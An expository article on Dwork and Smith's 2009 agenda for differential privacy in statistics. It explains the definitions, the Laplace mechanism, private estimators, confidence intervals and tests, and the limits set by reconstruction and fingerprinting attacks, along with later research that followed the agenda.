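# Dwork and Smith's 2009 agenda for differential privacy in statistics

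## The 2009 article and the statisticians it addressed

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing statistics about a group of people while limiting what the release can reveal about any one of them. A data holder adds randomness to its results so that they would look much the same whether or not a given person's record was in the data. Theoretical computer scientists developed the idea in the early 2000s, but statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s under the name of statistical disclosure limitation. Census bureaus and health agencies promise confidentiality to survey respondents, then publish tables and files drawn from their answers. To protect these publications, statisticians suppress small cells, coarsen categories, swap values between records, add noise, or replace real records with synthetic data.

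*Differential Privacy for Statistics* (Dwork and Smith, 2009) explains differential privacy to statisticians who used an older approach to protecting data. Cynthia Dwork, then at Microsoft Research, and Adam Smith, then at Pennsylvania State University, had introduced its central technique in 2006 with Frank McSherry and Kobbi Nissim. The article reviews the definition, surveys the first private estimators and sets out eight directions for research.

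The article grew out of two talks at a workshop, "Data Confidentiality: The Next Five Years", which the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS) held in Hyattsville, Maryland, on 1–2 May 2008. According to the NISS programme, Dwork and Smith opened the first session. A draft of the article is dated 14 January 2009. The final version appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality*, a new open-access journal that Dwork had founded with two statisticians, Stephen Fienberg of Carnegie Mellon University and Alan Karr, the director of NISS. The journal's *First Issue Editorial* listed the readers the journal was meant to bring together, including national statistical offices, computer scientists, lawyers, health researchers and survey designers. The special issue is dated 2009, but on 1 March 2010 NISS announced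 that it had just been released, and many later papers date the article to 2010.

### Why the authors gave up Dalenius's goal

Dwork and Smith write that their effort began in the summer of 2002. They pictured a trusted data holder ("in our minds, the Census Bureau") that collects sensitive answers from a large sample and wants to publish facts about the population. Their first goal came from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is secure if seeing the encrypted message doesn't help anyone compute anything about the original. Similarly, access to a database should not help anyone learn about an individual.

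The statistician Tore Dalenius had published a very similar idea in 1977, although Dwork and Smith did not know his paper when they began. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reproduces his definition, under which a disclosure takes place if the released statistics allow someone to determine a person's value on some characteristic more accurately than would be possible without them. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, presented preventing all such disclosures as a goal that Dalenius had set for databases. But the American officials who adopted his definition called the concept very broad and warned that requiring zero risk in this sense would end a large proportion of the releases agencies were then making. Practising statisticians had therefore already declined to demand complete protection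 against such disclosures before computer scientists proved that no useful database can provide it.

Their example is about Terry Gross, the American radio interviewer. Suppose a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, nobody can find these averages any other way, and someone knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can use the database to work out Gross's exact height, but would learn almost nothing about it from the two-inch difference alone.

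In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) turned the story into a theorem. If a release is useful, an analyst learns from it some answers that were hard to guess beforehand. One can extract nearly random bits from those answers and use them as a key to encrypt a secret about some person. The encrypted secret is the outside information, and it corresponds to the two inches in the story. It looks like random noise on its own, but anyone who has the release can rebuild the key and read the secret. Making the answers approximate does not prevent this, because error-correcting codes let the attacker recover the key anyway. Dwork and Naor argue that the release's usefulness is itself the obstacle to preventing disclosure, but they concede that the attacker in the proof is "arguably contrived" and do not conclude that work on disclosure should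 stop.

Even if Gross had refused to take part, an attacker could have learned her height, because the database reveals a fact about Lithuanian women. Dwork and Smith therefore compared the risk to a person whose data are in the database with the risk to the same person if they are left out, rather than comparing what an attacker knows before and after seeing the release. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover a woman, her chance of coverage should be almost the same whether or not she took part. The insurer may still learn that people like her fall ill more often. Differential privacy does not prevent that inference, and statistical agencies would hardly want it to, since agencies exist to publish such facts.

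### The definitions

Let K be the randomized procedure that the data holder runs, and let x and x′ be two data sets that are identical except that one contains one additional person's row. K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the procedure's random choices. The definition requires no assumptions about how the data arose, what the attacker already knows or how much computing power the attacker has. Dwork and Smith thought it essential that privacy protection hold even when an attacker has outside information. They pointed to researchers who had re-identified people in supposedly anonymous medical records and Netflix film ratings by matching the data with other sources.

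The privacy parameter ε is public, and smaller values mean more privacy. Dwork and Smith had in mind values such as 0.01, 0.1 or, in some cases, ln 2 or ln 3. They called the choice of ε "essentially a social question". At 0.01 one person's presence can change the probability of any outcome by about 1 per cent, at 0.1 by about 10 per cent, and at ln 3 by a factor of three.

It is not obvious how much protection a factor of three gives, and Dwork and Smith added an example in the published version. An analyst asks whether a certain person is in a database of web searches and looked up an embarrassing medical condition three times in the past week, then reads the randomized response as yes or no. If the analyst would read it as yes with probability below 1/7 when the person is absent, that probability stays below 3/7 when the person is present and made the searches, so "no" remains the more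 likely reading. If the analyst would read it as yes half the time when the person is absent, the reading is wrong at least one time in six even when the person is present and made the searches, so a "yes" is only weak evidence that they did.

Dwork and Smith also explained why the guarantee limits a ratio of probabilities rather than a difference. A limit on the difference would allow an agency to publish a few complete survey records chosen at random, because each respondent would run only a small risk, even though somebody's data would always be published in full. A limit on the ratio forbids this, because if a record could never be published when its owner is left out of the survey, the same must be true when the owner is included.

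They did allow a small exception. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy the inequality becomes

Pr[K(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(x′) ∈ S] + δ,

which often permits less noise. The size of δ matters a good deal. Publishing one random record out of n satisfies this weaker condition with δ of about 1/n, so a δ of that size can let the lottery back in. Theorists usually required δ to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n.

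The basic definition also implies group privacy and composition. Group privacy means that changing k rows changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(kε). With ε = 0.1, that factor is at most exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 for a family of five or for one person who contributes five rows. Composition means that privacy losses add up. If an analyst asks q questions and the data holder answers each with an ε-differentially private procedure, the whole exchange is qε-differentially private, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

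### Laplace noise and a worked count

The standard way to meet the definition is to compute the true answer and add noise, but naive versions of this fail. If the noise is symmetric around zero, an analyst can repeat the question and average the noise away. The data holder can't always prevent this by returning the stored answer when a question recurs, because in a rich enough query language no algorithm can always tell whether two differently worded questions are the same. Detecting repeats would also not stop every attack, since Irit Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 how to attack a database with random, unrelated questions.

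The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the statistic f, written Δf. This is the most that f can change when one person is added to or removed from any possible data set. If f has several components, their absolute changes are added together. The Laplace mechanism releases f(x) plus a random draw from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δf/ε. The distribution is symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero. Its density at y is exp(−|y|/b)/(2b), and its standard deviation is √2 × b.

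The proof takes a few lines. For any output r, the density is proportional to exp(−|f(x) − r| × ε/Δf) when the data set is x, and the same expression with x′ gives the density for its neighbour. Dividing one by the other leaves

exp((|f(x′) − r| − |f(x) − r|) × ε/Δf).

By the triangle inequality, the difference in the inner brackets is at most |f(x) − f(x′)|, which is at most Δf by the definition of sensitivity. The ratio is therefore at most exp(ε). (The printed article has exp(−ε) here, which is a sign error.) Since the bound holds for each output, it holds for every set of outputs.

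A counting query returns the number of people in the data with some property, such as diabetes. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. With ε = 0.1, the noise has scale 10 and a standard deviation of about 14, and 95 per cent of the time it moves the count by less than 30. The noise does not depend on the size of the data set. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, about half of whom have the condition, random sampling alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 16, so the privacy noise roughly doubles the variance. In a sample of a million, the standard deviation from sampling is 500, and the privacy noise barely increases it.

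Answering more questions under the same total ε requires more noise. To answer 100 separate counts within a total ε of 0.1, the simple rule multiplies the noise by 100, giving each count a standard deviation of about 1,400. The data holder can sometimes add much less noise by treating the counts as one query. If the 100 counts are the cells of a table in which each person falls into exactly one cell, adding a person changes the whole table by only 1, and noise with a standard deviation of about 14 per cell is enough. Much of official statistics consists of tables, but a person appears in many of them.

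For other statistics, sensitivity is harder to use because it has to cover the worst case. The median of a set of incomes usually changes little when one person leaves, but in some data sets it jumps across a wide gap. The local sensitivity, which is the most the statistic can change when one person joins or leaves the data set actually held, is often far smaller than the worst case. But a data holder cannot simply scale the noise to it, because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could itself reveal information about them.

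### Speaking to statisticians

Dwork and Smith also judged private methods by standards that statisticians already used. One was Fisher information, which measures how much information a single observation carries about an unknown parameter and so determines the accuracy of the maximum likelihood estimator in large samples. Smith had constructed a private estimator that is asymptotically efficient, meaning that its error matches that benchmark as the sample grows. The other was robust statistics, the study of procedures that a few extreme data points cannot greatly distort. Robust statistics limits the influence of any single record because the record may be wrong, and differential privacy does so to protect the person the record describes. Dwork and Jing Lei had used this similarity to build private versions of the median and of regression.

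The statisticians who ran the 2008 workshop found differential privacy promising but unproven. Their summary, *Data Confidentiality* (Kinney, Karr and Gonzalez 2009), described two fields that had worked on the same problem largely in isolation. Statisticians mostly altered the data, which allowed some analysis of how useful the result remained but often left the privacy risk vague. Differential privacy altered the answers to queries and quantified the protection, but little was known about how it affected utility or how it would work in complex analyses.

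They also thought agencies needed methods and tools for making sound decisions, and doubted that more techniques were the most urgent need. Everyone agreed in principle that an agency should measure the risk and utility of each possible release and choose among them, but Kinney and colleagues wrote that the inability to do this in practice "remains nearly total". No usable guidance existed even for setting the parameters of a given method. Leaving the choice of ε to society was a reasonable position for two theorists, but it gave agencies another decision of this kind.

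Within months, in June 2009, Dwork, Smith, Fienberg and the statistician Aleksandra Slavković made the next attempt to join the fields by proposing a week-long workshop at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles. Their proposal, *Statistical and Learning-Theoretic Challenges in Data Privacy* (Dwork, Fienberg and colleagues, 2009), described a theoretical gap between the fields. Computer scientists had asked how closely a private answer approximates the value of a function on the data in hand, whereas statisticians want to learn about the population behind the data. The organizers therefore asked when private procedures converge to the true model, how fast they converge, and whether some tasks, such as finding outliers, inherently conflict with privacy.

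The workshop took place in February 2010 with 23 speakers (Slavkovic and Smith, 2012, *Special Issue on Statistical and Learning-Theoretic Challenges in Data Privacy*). In the blog post *IPAM Workshop Wrap-Up* (2010), Smith thought the tone had changed since the first joint meeting, held in Bertinoro in 2005. Statisticians at that meeting had resisted spelling out their procedures, arguing that analysis is as much art as science. In 2010 they brought algorithms and well-defined objectives. Smith also noticed that most of the people who had come only to listen were computer scientists, though he recognized one postdoc from statistics among them.

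A paper from that workshop shows how much disagreement remained. In *Minimaxity, Statistical Thinking and Differential Privacy*, Wasserman (2012), a statistician who had worked on private methods himself, wrote that he knew of no colleague who would analyse data by sending queries to a server. Statisticians plot the data, fit a model, examine what it fails to explain and try another. They can rarely say in advance which procedures they will need, so they would rather have a sanitized data set. But when a large table has few people and many empty cells, he warned, differential privacy produces a data set that is mostly noise. This problem would remain even if computer scientists gave statisticians sanitized data sets instead of answers to queries.

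### The eight directions

Dwork and Smith ended their article with these directions for research:

1. Noise for counting queries: when is the noise too great, and which statistical analyses does it rule out?
2. Noise for general queries: what other techniques can reduce it when a statistic is stable on the actual data but not in the worst case?
3. Failing to give differential privacy: how bad is a weaker guarantee, and can one still protect people against attackers with outside information?
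4. False distributional assumptions: what becomes of the accuracy results when the data do not follow the assumed model?
5. Larger δ: would a value such as 1/n² make difficult tasks easy while still protecting people?
6. More statistical tasks: which methods can have private versions, and can researchers build a library of them to match the software packages R and SAS?
7. Social networks: what should privacy mean when data describe relationships between people, and how can one measure a network privately?
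8. Synthetic data: when can a data holder generate useful artificial records privately, and could even crude ones help analysts to decide what to ask?

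## Private estimators: the results of 2009 and what followed

The questions about noise for general queries and about false distributional assumptions came out of estimators built shortly before by Smith and by Dwork and Lei. Dwork and Smith wrote that Smith's result, the more ambitious of the two, provides privacy at "no asymptotic cost to accuracy" for a large class of statistical models.

### Smith's estimator

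Smith (2008), in *Efficient, Differentially Private Point Estimators*, supposed that n records are independent draws from a model with an unknown parameter θ, and that θ lies in a known range of width Λ. The data holder takes four steps:

1. Split the n records into k separate blocks of n/k records.
2. In each block, compute the maximum likelihood estimate (the value of θ that makes the block's records most probable) and correct it for bias.
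3. Average the k estimates.
4. Add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Λ/(kε) and release the result.

Each person's record is in only one block. Replacing it changes that block's estimate by at most Λ, whatever the new record is, so the average changes by at most Λ/k. The last step adds the noise that the Laplace mechanism requires for a statistic with that sensitivity. This argument does not depend on the model, so the estimator is private even if the model is wrong.

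Accuracy depends on the number of blocks, k. If k is too small, one person has a large influence on the average, so the noise must be large. The noise variance is 2Λ²/(k²ε²), which is negligible next to the sampling variance, of order 1/n, only if k is much larger than √n/ε. If k is too large, each block is small, and maximum likelihood estimates from small samples tend to be biased in the same direction. Averaging does not remove this shared bias. After the correction, the bias is of order (k/n)^(3/2), and its square is negligible next to 1/n only if k is much smaller than n^(2/3). So for a fixed ε, k must lie between √n and n^(2/3).

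Smith set k close to n^(3/5) and obtained a mean squared error of

(1/(nI(θ))) × (1 + O(n^(−1/5) ε^(−6/5))),

where I(θ) is the Fisher information. The first factor is the large-sample error of the ordinary maximum likelihood estimator. The O term is the proportional increase due to privacy, up to a constant that Smith did not work out. It goes to zero as n grows, which is what "no asymptotic cost" means, but dividing it by ten takes a sample 100,000 times as large.

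Suppose a data holder uses the method to estimate a proportion, such as the share of people with diabetes, from a million records. Here Λ is 1, and k = 5,000 lies between √n = 1,000 and n^(2/3) = 10,000. If the true share is near a half, sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.0005. At ε = 1, the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 0.00028, which makes the total error about 15 per cent larger than sampling error alone. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0028, nearly six times that of the sampling error, and the private estimate from a million people is about as accurate as an ordinary estimate from 30,000. Changing k would not make the theorem apply at ε = 0.1, because the lower limit, √n/ε, is then 10,000, the same as the upper limit.

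Adding Laplace noise directly to the proportion does far better. One person can change the proportion by only 1/n, so at ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.000014, two hundred times smaller. This amounts to Smith's method with k = n, which works here because a sample proportion is unbiased. The block method adds more noise because it allows for the possibility that one record moves a block's estimate across its whole range. The extra noise is justified for models such as a mixture of three normal distributions, where no short list of totals summarizes the data and there is no obvious quantity to add noise to.

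### Propose, test, release

Dwork and Lei started from robust estimators such as the median. Changing one record usually moves these estimators little in typical samples from a reasonable distribution, but sensitivity has to cover the worst case. If 501 people earn nothing and 500 earn a million, changing one person's income from zero to a million moves the median from zero to a million. Such data are unlikely, but the Laplace mechanism has to add enough noise to cover them, whatever the actual data.

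Dwork and Lei (2008), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, avoided this with a procedure they called propose-test-release. The data holder proposes a bound on the local sensitivity, tests privately whether the data satisfy the bound with a margin, and either releases the statistic with noise scaled to the bound or returns "No Reply".

Their algorithm for the interquartile range, the gap between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted data, shows the steps. The data holder takes the logarithm of the range, to base 1 + 1/ln n, and divides the number line into bins of width 1. For the test, the data holder counts how many people's data would have to change to move the logarithm out of its bin. This count has sensitivity 1, so the data holder can add ordinary Laplace noise to it. If the noisy count is at most (ln n)² + 1, which is about 192 for a million records,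 the output is "No Reply". Otherwise no single person can move the logarithm out of its bin, so noise scaled to the bin width is enough to hide anyone. A logarithm close to the edge of a bin would fail the test only because of where the edge lies, so the data holder also tries a second set of bins, shifted by half a width.

The test can pass by chance when it should fail, so the guarantee is (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with a negligible δ. Privacy again needs no assumptions about the data. For accuracy, Dwork and Lei assumed independent draws from a distribution with positive density at both quartiles. They proved that, as the sample grows, the chance of no reply goes to zero and the released value converges to the true interquartile range. They also argued that little is lost when the output is "No Reply", since an interquartile range that doubles when one person leaves is uninformative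 about the population anyway.

Convergence is slow, as they acknowledged. The whole algorithm uses four times the ε of a single step, so an overall ε of 1 means running each step at 0.25. With a million records, noise of one standard deviation then multiplies or divides the true range by about 1.5. They wanted to show that the approach was feasible rather than find the best bin width, and they noted that much narrower bins would also work. Still, they could use even a rough scale to set the bin width for the median. This gave them the first private median that did not require knowing the range of the data in advance.

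### Smooth and inverse sensitivity

When Dwork and Smith asked for further ways to reduce noise for general queries, they already had three: Smith's block method, propose-test-release and smooth sensitivity. Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced smooth sensitivity in 2007. It replaces the local sensitivity with an upper bound that changes by at most a small fixed factor when one record changes, so the amount of noise reveals very little about that record.

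Asi and Duchi (2020), in *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy*, studied an approach based on inverse sensitivity that had circulated informally among researchers for years. Sensitivity measures how far the answer can move when one record changes, while inverse sensitivity is the number of records, k, that would have to change for a given value t to become the correct answer. Changing one person's record alters k by at most 1, for any t and any data. The data holder can therefore draw an answer at random, giving each t a weight of exp(−εk/2), and the result is ε-differentially private with no δ.

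For the median, the number is how many records lie between t and the true median. At ε = 0.1, a value 100 records away from the median gets less than 1 per cent of the median's weight. When the data are dense around the median, those 100 records span a very short distance, so the answer is accurate in exactly the cases where the median is stable.

Asi and Duchi's private median is a large improvement over smooth sensitivity. They assumed independent draws from a distribution with a continuous, positive density near the median, and data limited to a known range. Under these assumptions, their private median matches the large-sample accuracy of the ordinary median as long as ε is well above (log n)/√n. Smooth sensitivity with Laplace noise requires ε well above the square root of that quantity. For a million records, ignoring constants, the two thresholds are about 0.014 and 0.12, so a data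 holder who wanted ε = 0.1 could expect a private median nearly as accurate as the ordinary one only from Asi and Duchi's method.

They also showed that inverse sensitivity is close to optimal. On a given data set, the smallest error possible under differential privacy depends on how far the statistic can move when about 1/ε records change. Inverse sensitivity comes within a constant factor of this limit for many well-behaved real-valued statistics, and within a factor of order log n in general. Propose-test-release can do much worse, because a single unstable data set near the real one is enough to make it return no answer or add a lot of noise.

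### Robustness and privacy as near equivalents

Dwork and Lei had used robust estimators as raw material. Later work showed that the connection runs in both directions.

Private estimators are robust because of group privacy. If an accurate private estimator misses its target with probability p, it misses the same target with probability at most p × exp(kε) after someone corrupts k records. With ε = 0.1 and 50 corrupted records, a failure rate of one in 100,000 rises to at most about one in 670.

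Turning a robust estimator into a private one is harder. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gave a two-step algorithm that resembles propose-test-release followed by inverse sensitivity. Each candidate parameter value has a score, measured in records. The data holder first accepts the data set with a probability that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the best score gets worse. If the data set is accepted, the data holder draws a value with probability proportional to exp(−ε × score), leaving out candidates with very bad scores. The version with this acceptance step gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy and sometimes produces no output.

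In *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) gave the first method for turning any estimator that withstands deliberate corruption of its data into one that satisfies ε-differential privacy, without needing to know how the estimator works. They wrote that all earlier general conversions had led to suboptimal error rates.

How robust the original estimator has to be depends on the number of parameters, d. Each wrong answer gets an exponentially small weight, but there are many more wrong answers than right ones, and their volume grows like a d-th power. Their total weight stays small only if an attacker would have to corrupt more than roughly d/ε records, times a logarithmic factor, to move the estimate far. This requirement is mild for a single median but demanding for a thousand averages.

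### What privacy costs in many dimensions

Every private method faces that difficulty. Kamath and Ullman (2020), in *A Primer on Private Statistics*, considered estimating the means of d quantities, each between −1 and 1. Without privacy, the best guaranteed squared error, summed over the d quantities, is d/n. Privacy adds a term of order d²/(ε²n²), up to logarithmic factors, which no private method can avoid.

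In the proof, an attacker knows the population means and one person's data and wants to tell whether that person was in the sample. The attacker subtracts the population means from both the released means and the person's data, then checks whether the two sets of differences point the same way. If the person was not in the sample, they agree only by chance. Any accurate release must correlate slightly with the data of each person in the sample, and when many means are released, these correlations add up to a detectable total. Privacy requires that the attacker be unable to tell the two cases apart, so the release has to be less accurate.

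The second term overtakes the first when n falls below about d/ε². For 1,000 averages at ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 people. The lower bound in the proof has a constant of 1/2304, so it establishes how the error due to privacy depends on d, n and ε much more firmly than how large that error would be in an actual survey. The bound is also compatible with Smith's theorem, which keeps the number of parameters fixed while n goes to infinity. "No asymptotic cost" is true under that condition but can be badly misleading for a data set with many variables.

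### When the model is wrong

If the records do not follow the assumed model, Smith's estimator remains private but converges to the best-fitting distribution in the wrong family. Classical statistics handles this with nonparametric methods, which do not assume a particular family, and Dwork and Smith asked what those methods would mean for privacy.

Histograms were the easy case, since each person falls into one bin and adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count is enough. Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou (2010) judged such releases by how quickly they approach the true distribution. If the density has a bounded slope, a million records call for about 100 bins of some 10,000 people each, and a typical count has a sampling error of about 100. Privacy noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 14, which adds little to that error. With 1,000 records in ten bins, the sampling error is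 about 10, less than the privacy noise.

In general, the squared error of a well-chosen private histogram is of order n^(−2/3) + 1/(nε), so privacy affects the rate only when ε falls below about n^(−1/3). Rina Foygel Barber and John Duchi proved in 2014 that no private method can improve on this rate for such densities.

Kernel estimators replace every record with a small smooth bump and add the bumps together. To Dwork and Smith, they had seemed to need "a very different perspective". The output is a whole curve, and adding separate noise at every point would use up the privacy budget. Rob Hall, Alessandro Rinaldo and Wasserman solved this in 2013 by adding a single random smooth curve, drawn from a Gaussian process and scaled to the most that one person's bump can change the whole curve. Their method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

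### Confidence intervals and tests

Statisticians also need confidence intervals, which under differential privacy must account for the added noise as well as sampling error. An average of unbounded quantities has infinite sensitivity, so the data holder usually sets limits in advance and clips any value beyond them to the nearest limit. This clipping can do more damage than the noise or the sampling error. In *Unbiased Statistical Estimation and Valid Confidence Intervals Under Differential Privacy*, Covington, He and colleagues (2021) simulated 10,000 simple regressions, clipping the highest 0.1 per cent of outcomes and adding no privacy noise. About half of the 95 per cent intervals missed the true slope, and all of them missed it when 1 per cent of outcomes were clipped. Their method estimates the spread of results across blocks of data, but it requires the analyst to supply bounds and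 a suitably heavy-tailed family of distributions.

Newer methods assume less. Shoham, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Nonparametric Confidence Intervals Under Minimal Distributional Assumptions*, draw many small subsets of the data, run a private estimator on each and build the interval from the spread of the estimates. Almost any estimator will do, provided its error converges at a known rate to some limiting distribution, not necessarily a normal one, and the privacy noise becomes small relative to sampling error. The guarantee is asymptotic, and the subset size is chosen by rules of thumb. Their main experiments used ε = 5, which lets one person's data change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 148. Dwork and Smith had in mind a factor of three at most, so good intervals at ε = 5 are weak evidence that the method would work at the privacy levels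 they proposed.

Each subset adds to the privacy loss, and analysts commonly want a thousand or more. In *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling*, Pandey, Loh and colleagues (2026) compute the subset results without noise, then add noise once, to the number that sets the interval's width. If they draw each subset without replacement, the total privacy loss no longer depends on the number of subsets. The method needs an estimator whose ordinary or smooth sensitivity is small and easy to compute. For a median, the density near the median must not be close to zero. If it is, the interval is still private but may cover the true value less often than it should.

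Hypothesis tests have advanced similarly. Without privacy, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses. A most powerful private test also exists, but no general formula for it is known. Chen, Pasupathy and Awan (2026), in *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses*, came close for one-dimensional problems, with tests that in large samples need essentially no more data than the best non-private ones. They used Gaussian differential privacy, a related definition based on how hard it is to tell two normal distributions apart. Survival data are more difficult because each patient's contribution depends on who else is still under observation. Hung and Yu (2026), in *Differentially private hypothesis testing in survival analysis*, studied tests of the coefficients in the Cox model, the standard model for such data. With d coefficients,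 privacy does not change the rate of their test between two specified sets of values once ε exceeds about √(d/n), or 0.03 for ten coefficients and 10,000 patients. Below that level, the optimal rate is unknown, because the rate their best test achieves and the limit they prove for any private test differ by a factor of about d in the privacy term. Hung (2026), in *Minimax signal detection in regression under differential privacy*, found, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest effect that a private test of whether any variable in a regression matters can detect. In linear regression, this result assumes almost nothing about the errors, only that they stay within some fixed bound with positive probability, but the explanatory variables must be well behaved.

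## How much noise is necessary, and whether weaker definitions help

Dwork and Smith's agenda began with counting queries. Earlier work had shown that a data holder can answer these queries under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with negligible δ, by adding noise whose variance grows more slowly than n, the number of people, as long as the number of queries also grows more slowly than n. Random sampling alone can give a count a variance as large as n/4, which exceeds the variance of the added noise when n is large. Dwork and Smith asked in which settings the distortion would still be unacceptable, and which statistical analyses it would rule out.

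### Reconstructing a data set from accurate counts

Dinur and Nissim's 2003 attack shows that no reasonable notion of privacy allows much less noise. Suppose each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether they have diabetes, and the attacker knows who is in the data. For every subset of these people, the data holder publishes how many have diabetes, with an error of at most αn. The attacker tries every assignment of bits and keeps one whose counts all lie within αn of the published counts. The true assignment passes this test, so the attacker always finds at least one that does.

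Any assignment the attacker finds is nearly right. Among the people without diabetes, the true count of diabetes cases is zero, so the published count is at most αn and the attacker's assignment wrongly labels at most 2αn of them as diabetic. By the same argument, the attacker misses at most 2αn people with diabetes. If n is 10,000 and every count is within 100 of the truth, the attacker gets at least 96 per cent of the bits right.

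The attack doesn't need 2ⁿ counts, which is more than anyone publishes. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues describe a version that uses about 2n carefully chosen counts. The attacker treats the counts as simultaneous equations with small errors, solves them, and rounds each solution to 0 or 1. This recovers nine in ten of the bits if every count is accurate to within about √n/13, which is seven people in a data set of 10,000. Noise of order √n is also enough to answer about n counts privately, so, up to constant factors, differential privacy requires no more noise than preventing this attack alone.

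### A hundred counts from 10,000 people

Those constant factors matter a lot at realistic sample sizes. Suppose an agency wants to publish 100 overlapping counts from a random sample of 10,000 people, with a total ε of 0.1. One person can change all 100 counts by 1 each, so the Laplace mechanism needs noise of scale 100/0.1 = 1,000. Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and its scale depends instead on the Euclidean length of that change, which is √100 = 10. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each count, and of the sampling error for a property that half the population has.

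| Number of counts | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 53 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,414 | about 530 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 141,000 | about 5,300 | 50 |

Even with Gaussian noise, each of the 100 counts has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1,000 people. The agency could not distinguish a disease that affects one person in 20 from one that affects nobody. Small cells in cross-tabulations would be useless, as would comparisons between groups whose counts differ by fewer than about 1,500. An analyst could still tell whether a quarter of the population has a property or half does.

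To keep the privacy noise below the sampling error, the agency could publish at most three counts. To publish all 100, it would need a sample of about 1.1 million or an ε of about 1. The older result about "fewer than n" queries is correct, but it leaves out a factor of roughly log(1/δ)/ε², which is about 1,400 here.

### Answering many more counts

Hardt and Rothblum (2010), in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, found a way to answer far more queries than independent noise allows. The data holder keeps a model of the data that initially gives equal weight to every possible record. The data holder answers each query from the model unless a private check shows that the model's answer is too far from the truth. In that case, the data holder releases a noisy version of the true answer and corrects the model by multiplying the weights of the relevant records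 by a factor slightly above or below 1.

Most of the privacy loss comes from these corrections, and there can't be many of them. Each one brings the model measurably closer to the real data. If there are N possible records and the data holder tolerates an error of α, as a fraction of n, about (log N)/α² corrections are enough. To answer k queries this way, the data holder needs a number of people of order

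√(log N × log(1/δ)) × log k / (εα²).

The error depends on the number of queries only through its logarithm. For a billion arbitrary counts on a million people with 40 yes-or-no attributes each, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, independent Gaussian noise would have a standard deviation of 1.7 million, more than the number of people. The formula gives an error of about 6 per cent of the sample, ignoring constants. But for the agency with 10,000 people and 100 counts, the same formula gives an error of about 30 per cent, much worse than adding Gaussian noise. The method also has to store a weight for every possible record, or about a trillion weights for 40 attributes.

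### Fingerprinting codes and the limits of any method

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that private multiplicative weights is close to the best possible. Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, a tool against piracy. A publisher hides a different string of bits, called a codeword, in each copy of a film. Several pirates may combine their copies to disguise the source, but wherever their codewords all have the same bit, the combined copy has that bit too. A set of codewords is a fingerprinting code if the publisher can still identify at least one of the pirates from the combined copy.

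Suppose each person's record is a codeword, with one attribute per bit, and a data holder releases the average of every attribute to within 1/3. The released average is at least 2/3 for any attribute where everyone has a 1, and at most 1/3 where everyone has a 0. Rounding the averages therefore gives a string that a group of pirates could have produced, and the tracing procedure identifies someone in the data. Under differential privacy, the procedure would have to identify that person almost as often if their record had been left out, which the code prevents. Codes for n people need only about n² bits, so a private release of d averages requires at least about √d people.

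Bun and colleagues combined this with earlier bounds. For some families of k counting queries about people with d yes-or-no attributes, where k is at least d/α², any (ε, δ)-differentially private method needs

n ≥ Ω̃(√d × log k / (α²ε)),

where Ω̃ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Sampling error alone requires about (log k)/α² people, so privacy multiplies the required sample by about √d/ε. In 2025 Xin Lyu and Kunal Talwar added the missing factor of √log(1/δ), which matches the upper bound when the data have many attributes.

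Steinke and Ullman proved in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) that, for d simple averages, n must be at least of order √(d log(1/δ))/(αε). Gaussian noise achieves this bound when α is the average error. If the agency's 100 counts concern 100 unrelated attributes, a better method could therefore reduce the noise of 530 by at most a constant factor.

Until 2026, less was known about ε-differential privacy with no δ. The best general error bound was of order (log N × log k/(nε))^(1/3), and Aleksandar Nikolov and Jonathan Ullman had conjectured in 2021 that the cube root could be replaced by a square root. The obstacle was composition. A method that works in T rounds can use a privacy parameter of only ε/T in each round if δ is zero, but about ε/√T if δ is positive.

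Fitzsimons (2026) proved the conjecture in *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* and checked the proof in Lean. The method starts from a version of multiplicative weights that only picks out queries the model gets wrong. Fitzsimons gives each possible sequence of picks the highest probability it has under any data set, after discounting each data set's probability by a factor of exp(−ε/2) for every record that differs from the real data. Changing one real record then alters each of these values by a factor of at most exp(ε/2). Rescaling the values to add up to 1 can add at most another factor of exp(ε/2), for a total of at most exp(ε). The idea extends the inverse sensitivity approach that Asi and Duchi studied for single statistics.

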